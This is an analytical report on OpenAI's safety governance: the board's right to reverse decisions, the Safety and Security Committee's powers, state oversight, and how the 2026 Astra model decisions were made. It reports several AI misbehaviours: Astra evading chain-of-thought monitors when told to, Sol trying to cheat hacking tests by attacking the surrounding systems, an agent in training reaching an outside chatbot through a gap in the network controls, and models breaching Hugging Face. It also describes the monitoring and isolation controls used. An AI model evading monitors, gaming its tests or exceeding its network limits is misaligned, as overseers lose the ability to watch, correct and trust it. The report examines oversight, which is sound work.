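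The memorandum also traces the SSC's authority to a unanimous written consent that the nonprofit's directors signed on 15 September 2024. OpenAI announced the committee's new role the next day. The memorandum quotes only one passage from the consent, about overseeing and reviewing safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. That passage does not mention reversing decisions, and OpenAI has not published the consent.

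Under both sets of terms, the SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model's risk is below the thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would prevent a release. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement had left unclear whether the committee could act alone. The attorneys general name only the committee, and California's memorandum describes this as an authority the SSC already has.

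California also required the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If every major launch needs the SSC's consent, this is a much stronger protection than the reversal right, because a launch would have to wait until the committee approved it. But "effective" could also mean that the SSC can block actions it objects to, while everything else goes ahead without its consent. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", but the practice at the time is not public. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general, but Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract to the public, not even what counts as "safety and security".

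The SSC's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and cannot be a director of the company. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives the information the company's directors regularly receive and any additional information they get about safety.

This partly makes up for the automatic reports that OpenAI dropped in version 2. But the chair's right depends on what the company's directors receive. If nobody sends them the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on a model, the chair has no claim to it under this term and would have to use the SSC's power to require reports.

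The SSC's powers are in addition to the reversal right. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the Preparedness Framework or a power to reverse decisions, so the clause in Appendix B remains in effect.

| | Reversal right | The SSC's powers under the 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | "The Board", probably the Foundation's | The SSC |
| What it covers | Leadership's decisions under the Preparedness Framework | Safety and security in developing and deploying models |
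| Possible effect | More caution or less | More safeguards, or a halt to a release |
| How OpenAI can change it | Leadership can amend the framework, and the Board may reverse the amendment | The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change |
| Who outside OpenAI can enforce it | Nobody under the framework itself | The California attorney general, through the Superior Court in San Francisco |

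The SSC's powers make the reversal right less necessary for launches, since a small committee can stop a release without persuading the rest of the board. Those powers also have firmer legal support, because the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, whereas OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework on its own at any time.

The Foundation's other directors might still try to lift a halt, since a board can usually overrule its own committee. The memorandum does not expressly forbid this. California could argue that such a vote broke OpenAI's promise that the SSC "will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and the argument would be stronger if the board lifted halts repeatedly.

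### Whether the committee has held back a model

Days after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed powers the SSC already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", a milder description than the power to halt a release. He also said the committee's work went well beyond catastrophic risk and included the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. He declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential.

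Kolter answered six months later, on 12 May 2026, while testifying in Musk's lawsuit. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) also reports his testimony about the two formal requests.

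Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence up to that point that OpenAI's directors had changed the timing of model releases. He described a routine in which the SSC reviews models before release and can delay them by asking questions. Version 2 does not mention a final review by the committee. The testimony also shows that outsiders could have concluded little from his earlier refusal to answer, although it is unclear whether either request came before that interview.

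Kolter's testimony does not show that the board used its reversal right. He described requests by the committee, not a vote by the full board to overturn a decision. If Leadership had not yet approved the releases, there was nothing to reverse. The word "requested" also leaves open whether Leadership could have refused. By Kolter's account there was no pushback, so this had not been tested. The quoted testimony does not identify the models or explain the committee's concerns.

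Critics have worried more about whether the SSC has enough help to find problems. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told the AP in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. The following September he co-signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, but the teams he described belong to the company the SSC oversees.

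Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had its own AI safety research staff, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain considered this a worrying description of a body that is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions. The criticism is fair, though Taylor had been asked about research, and a board can supervise safety work without doing it.

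Under the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore insist on analysts who report only to the SSC, although analysts on loan from the company might still worry about returning to a manager there.

When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026, OpenAI again gave the SSC the main oversight role. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. When he joined the SSC that September, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". To judge the committee by this standard, outsiders would need to see the 2024 resolution and the contract with the company,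 and to know which two models it asked to delay.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires.

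The new document covers smaller disasters than version 2. It applies to risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Version 2 covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also included harmful manipulation, which resembles the persuasion category it had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

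OpenAI OpCo LLC, the operating company, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code of Practice, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI will present material changes to the new framework to the SSC, which it describes as a committee of the Foundation's board, and to the Irish company's board. It will do so "for oversight", so neither body has to approve the changes.

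The reference to the Foundation supports the view that "the Board" in version 2 means the Foundation's board. But OpenAI did not define that term in the new framework or mention a right to reverse decisions. It also did not identify who approves a launch, writing only that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable. For more detail on deployment decisions, it directed readers to Appendix B of version 2, which it wrote before the for-profit had a separate board.

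If the Foundation's board stopped a launch worldwide, the Irish directors would have nothing to release. But the board can also use its reversal right to order a release that Leadership had held back, and the Irish directors might consider that model too risky for Europe. OpenAI has not explained publicly whether they could then keep it off the European market.

### Could California or the EU enforce the reversal clause?

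California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, for compliance with the law. Not For Private Gain called the newer document a "watered-down" version of the older one and argued that OpenAI could face penalties for breaching the newer one. The reversal clause appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so any conclusion about whether SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow that clause is an inference.

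The best argument that Appendix B binds OpenAI relies on the reference to it. OpenAI wrote that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and without Appendix B a reader cannot tell who makes the final decision to release a model. California could argue that OpenAI can't use the appendix to complete its account of how it governs deployment and then treat the appendix's contents as optional.

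The argument against is probably stronger. OpenAI cited Appendix B as a place to find "additional detail". It did not adopt the appendix as part of the new framework or promise there to follow it. It also distinguished the practices it uses to meet legal requirements from those that go beyond them. A court could reasonably conclude that the reference only tells readers where to find more information.

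Even if the reference did make Appendix B binding, the reversal clause would give California little to enforce. The clause says the Board "may" reverse a decision, so directors who read an alarming report and did nothing would not have broken it. California would have a stronger case if Leadership launched a model after the Board had reversed the decision to release it, or refused to give the SSC a report the committee had required. Either act would violate OpenAI's stated process, and California could seek a penalty if that process were part of the framework OpenAI had to follow.

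The position under EU rules is similar. OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes only to its Irish board, and the public Frontier Governance Framework does not give that board a right to reverse Leadership's decisions. OpenAI describes this document as a summary of its Safety and Security Framework, which the Code of Practice calls for, so the full version may explain more about who can stop a launch. OpenAI has also committed to writing and carrying out a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not adhered to the EU framework.

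The SSC's power to halt releases is in a signed agreement, so California has a clearer basis for protecting it than for enforcing the Board's right to reverse safety decisions. OpenAI could make clear which board holds that right by naming the Foundation's board in the next revision of the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that upcoming models required "a broader approach" that would build on and go beyond the current framework.

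## The Astra decisions of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rules for Critical models for the first time, because its model Astra was dangerously skilled at breaking into computer systems. Over the next four months OpenAI paused training, restarted it, released the model as GPT-6 Astra, held back one successor and released another. The board could have reversed any of these decisions, but OpenAI said little in its announcements about who had made them.

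### The rule for Critical models

Under version 2, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote that it would then "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

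No such standard existed in April 2025. Version 2 gives detailed examples of protections for High models but not for Critical ones. Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

Another passage in version 2 is less strict. It requires extra safeguards during development, but not a halt, for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The two passages are compatible if OpenAI stops work on a Critical model until it has written the standard, then continues under safeguards that meet it.

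### Slowing Astra without halting it

On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. The framework requires a halt to development for a model that has reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) instead reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that OpenAI would do so.

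OpenAI had a reasonable argument for continuing. It had found only that Astra might be Critical, and version 2 allows work on such a model under additional safeguards. OpenAI also tightened security without waiting for a final rating, which was the more cautious choice.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed larger pauses. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results on tasks it tries) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and the finding about Astra. It later described the two-week pause as a response to the breach, so that pause is weak evidence of how OpenAI applied the Critical rule.

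Some Astra training went on throughout, under new requirements:

- OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet, so that a single compromised service would not be enough to let a model out.
- It monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, at a cost of roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.
- If the monitoring system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were expected to pause the work.

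These requirements could serve as a Critical standard, but OpenAI did not call them one or add them to the framework.

Neither August post mentions the SAG, the SSC or the board. Both are credited to OpenAI and written as "we". The executives who discussed the slowdown publicly were all managers. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quoted Altman as saying it "is a good time to slow down", and Mia Glaese, a safety lead, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Altman is Leadership under the framework, which makes him the closest thing to a named decision-maker. If management ordered the pauses, as seems likely, the reversal right was not used, because nobody overruled Leadership.

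### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

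OpenAI said in the same post that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". In tests using requests meant to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. In another test, the models were given very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

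OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. One of the company's main safeguards is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had asked Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better than Sol at respecting safety restrictions. On 9 September it added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

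Under Version 2, Leadership decides whether to accept a remaining risk of this kind. A director could reasonably have agreed with the release or asked for a longer period of access for trusted testers only.

Whether OpenAI followed its Critical rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. In its favor, the company described much stricter controls in August and restarted the large run only after adding new safety and security requirements. But it judged Astra's release by whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is also version 2's test for High models. It has not published a general Critical standard that a director could apply to the next model. OpenAI also released Astra without first updating the framework, though it had said only that it expected to update it, not that it would.

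OpenAI respected the purpose of the rule more than its wording. It accepted real delays and costs, but in practice it replaced "halt until there is a standard" with "continue the work that meets our new controls". A formal amendment would have given the board a specific text to accept or reverse. OpenAI instead made the change by reinterpreting the rule, which directors could easily miss.

The system card's opening safety overview and its account of Astra's internal use do not identify who approved the release. Under version 2, Altman or his designee should have approved it. The SSC may have reviewed the results, as OpenAI said it did for o1 in 2024. If so, its newest member, Christiano, probably played little part, because he announced his appointment six days after the launch. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to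 an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused its most capable models again that month. On 20 September, its monitors caught an AI agent in training sending questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network controls. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a person began checking within about 18 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of those models until 1 October.

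During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior.

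Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Under version 2, the leader of the safety organization helps the SAG oversee the framework. Jain would have acted as Leadership only if Altman had delegated this decision to her, and there is no public evidence that he did. The SSC could also have prompted the delay, since Kolter had testified in May that the committee sometimes held up models by asking for more information. But no public account connects the committee or the board to GPT-6.1 Astra.

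On the same day, OpenAI proposed new controls on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that the senior managers reviewing the case would include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each reviewer should be able to veto the run. OpenAI had begun to put the recommendations into practice.

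Wasil had proposed similar individual vetoes in 2023. The vetoes would let each of these managers stop a training run before it continued, which is a stronger power over training than the directors have. The reviewers in IT之家's account are all managers, so directors would still need someone to tell them about a disputed run.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the November process

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that month, describes how a model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may review decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees those decisions.

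This describes the directors' role more clearly than the August posts do, and it supports the view that the Foundation's board holds the reversal right. But it is a general statement about oversight, so it does not establish that the committee examined GPT-6.2 Astra, or did so before the launch.

The word "may" could seem to weaken version 2's requirement that the SAG review every deployment the framework covers. It could also reflect the November post's broader scope, which includes everyday research decisions that the SAG never had to review.

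| Date in 2026 | Decision | People or groups named | Board-level review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability and pauses some work on Astra | None | None known |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and keeps its largest run on hold | Altman and Glaese comment | None known |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | None | None known |
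| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | None in the safety overview | None known |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra | Jain explains the decision | None known |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | The SAG, in a general description of the process | General oversight by the SSC |

### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

In its 18 August post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organizations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document mostly from 2023. That understates the April 2025 revision, which had already changed the risk categories, the release rules and how information reaches directors.

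OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. Its *Safety* page listed nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, including new rules for how its models should behave, but no new framework. The company said in September that it was working on a framework for its safety-case practices, but did not say whether this would be part of the Preparedness Framework. There is therefore no new board clause to compare with Appendix B. The board could still reverse the new text, as it could any amendment to the framework.

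Version 2 describes the decision to release a model in some detail, but the most important Astra decisions in August were about training. A new version could specify who decides to resume a paused run and require that person to notify the SSC beforehand. Without such a rule, the directors may learn about a restart when the public does. OpenAI announced the restart of 28 August four days after it happened.

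### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

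In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued, in an article written before OpenAI responded, that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

The decision chain begins with the people who test the models. Under the beta framework, the Preparedness team brought their evidence together, but version 2 does not say who writes the Capabilities Report. If the specialists work separately, each may write a sound report without anyone noticing that two moderate results are dangerous in combination. For example, a model that is good at both hacking and AI research might be able to weaken the controls on its own training.

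There is a good case for the arrangement OpenAI described. A cyber specialist who works alongside security engineers may understand a model like Astra better than a generalist would, and Jain can combine the results. OpenAI identified Astra as a possible Critical model about a week after the reported breakup, so its testers could evidently still raise an alarm. However, more of the directors' information now depends on one manager. If Jain discounts a warning, the SAG may give it less attention and the SSC may never ask about it.

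OpenAI was also changing the management above the testers. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. That executive could move researchers quickly onto a safety problem, but would also be accountable for any delays a safety warning caused.

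### Outside assessors and dismissed employees

Directors could learn more from people who do not report to OpenAI's managers. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Apollo and METR had tested GPT-4o and o1, in some cases with very little or no time before the launch. Assessors who already work on site could start earlier.

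OpenAI presented the program as a way to give "people" a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk, so its stated audience is the public. The assessors would be most useful to the reversal right if they could take a concern directly to the SSC before Leadership approved a launch.

The assessors' access also limits what they could tell a director. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers considered the pilot far more restrictive.

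In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, tried to reach the directors through an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council as the groups responsible for overseeing safety. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns openly and to work with outside experts.

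Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni have an interest in how people see their dismissals, and they denied being the source of a press leak. Their view of the working atmosphere is still relevant because they had worked on the problems the directors needed to understand. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, Wang had helped lead the safety-case program, and Balesni had worked on alignment tests. If people in such jobs stop speaking freely, the SSC may not know which reports to demand.

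### Management restraint or a dormant right

One explanation for the board's apparent silence is that Leadership's decisions were already cautious. OpenAI paused training, limited access to Astra's most dangerous abilities and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A board that wanted caution would have had no reason to reverse any of these decisions. It would be unfair to fault the directors because Leadership did what they might otherwise have ordered.

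This explains the pauses and the delay well, but not the decisions to go ahead. OpenAI continued some work on Astra despite a rule that pointed towards a halt, restarted its largest run, and released its first Critical model before updating the framework. It also accepted that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring. The directors may have agreed with all of these choices, and OpenAI had respectable arguments for each. But the choices were large and disputable enough that one would expect an active board to have examined them.

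OpenAI announced no review of Astra, although it had announced one for o1, a much less dangerous model. Critics could therefore conclude that the board's right to reverse safety decisions remains in the framework but plays no part in real decisions.

OpenAI's announcements are an unreliable record of what its directors do. The SSC's two formal requests for delays became public only when Kolter testified. The committee could have questioned the Astra results just as privately, and a few questions from Kolter in late August might have changed the terms of the release.

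The full board's right to reverse decisions is probably dormant, since nobody is known to have used it or threatened to use it over Astra. It is much less certain that the SSC is dormant, because it has a record of acting privately. To tell whether the SSC agreed with the Astra decisions or neglected to review them, outsiders would need to know whether it received the SAG's recommendation on Astra before 3 September, and what it asked for in response.
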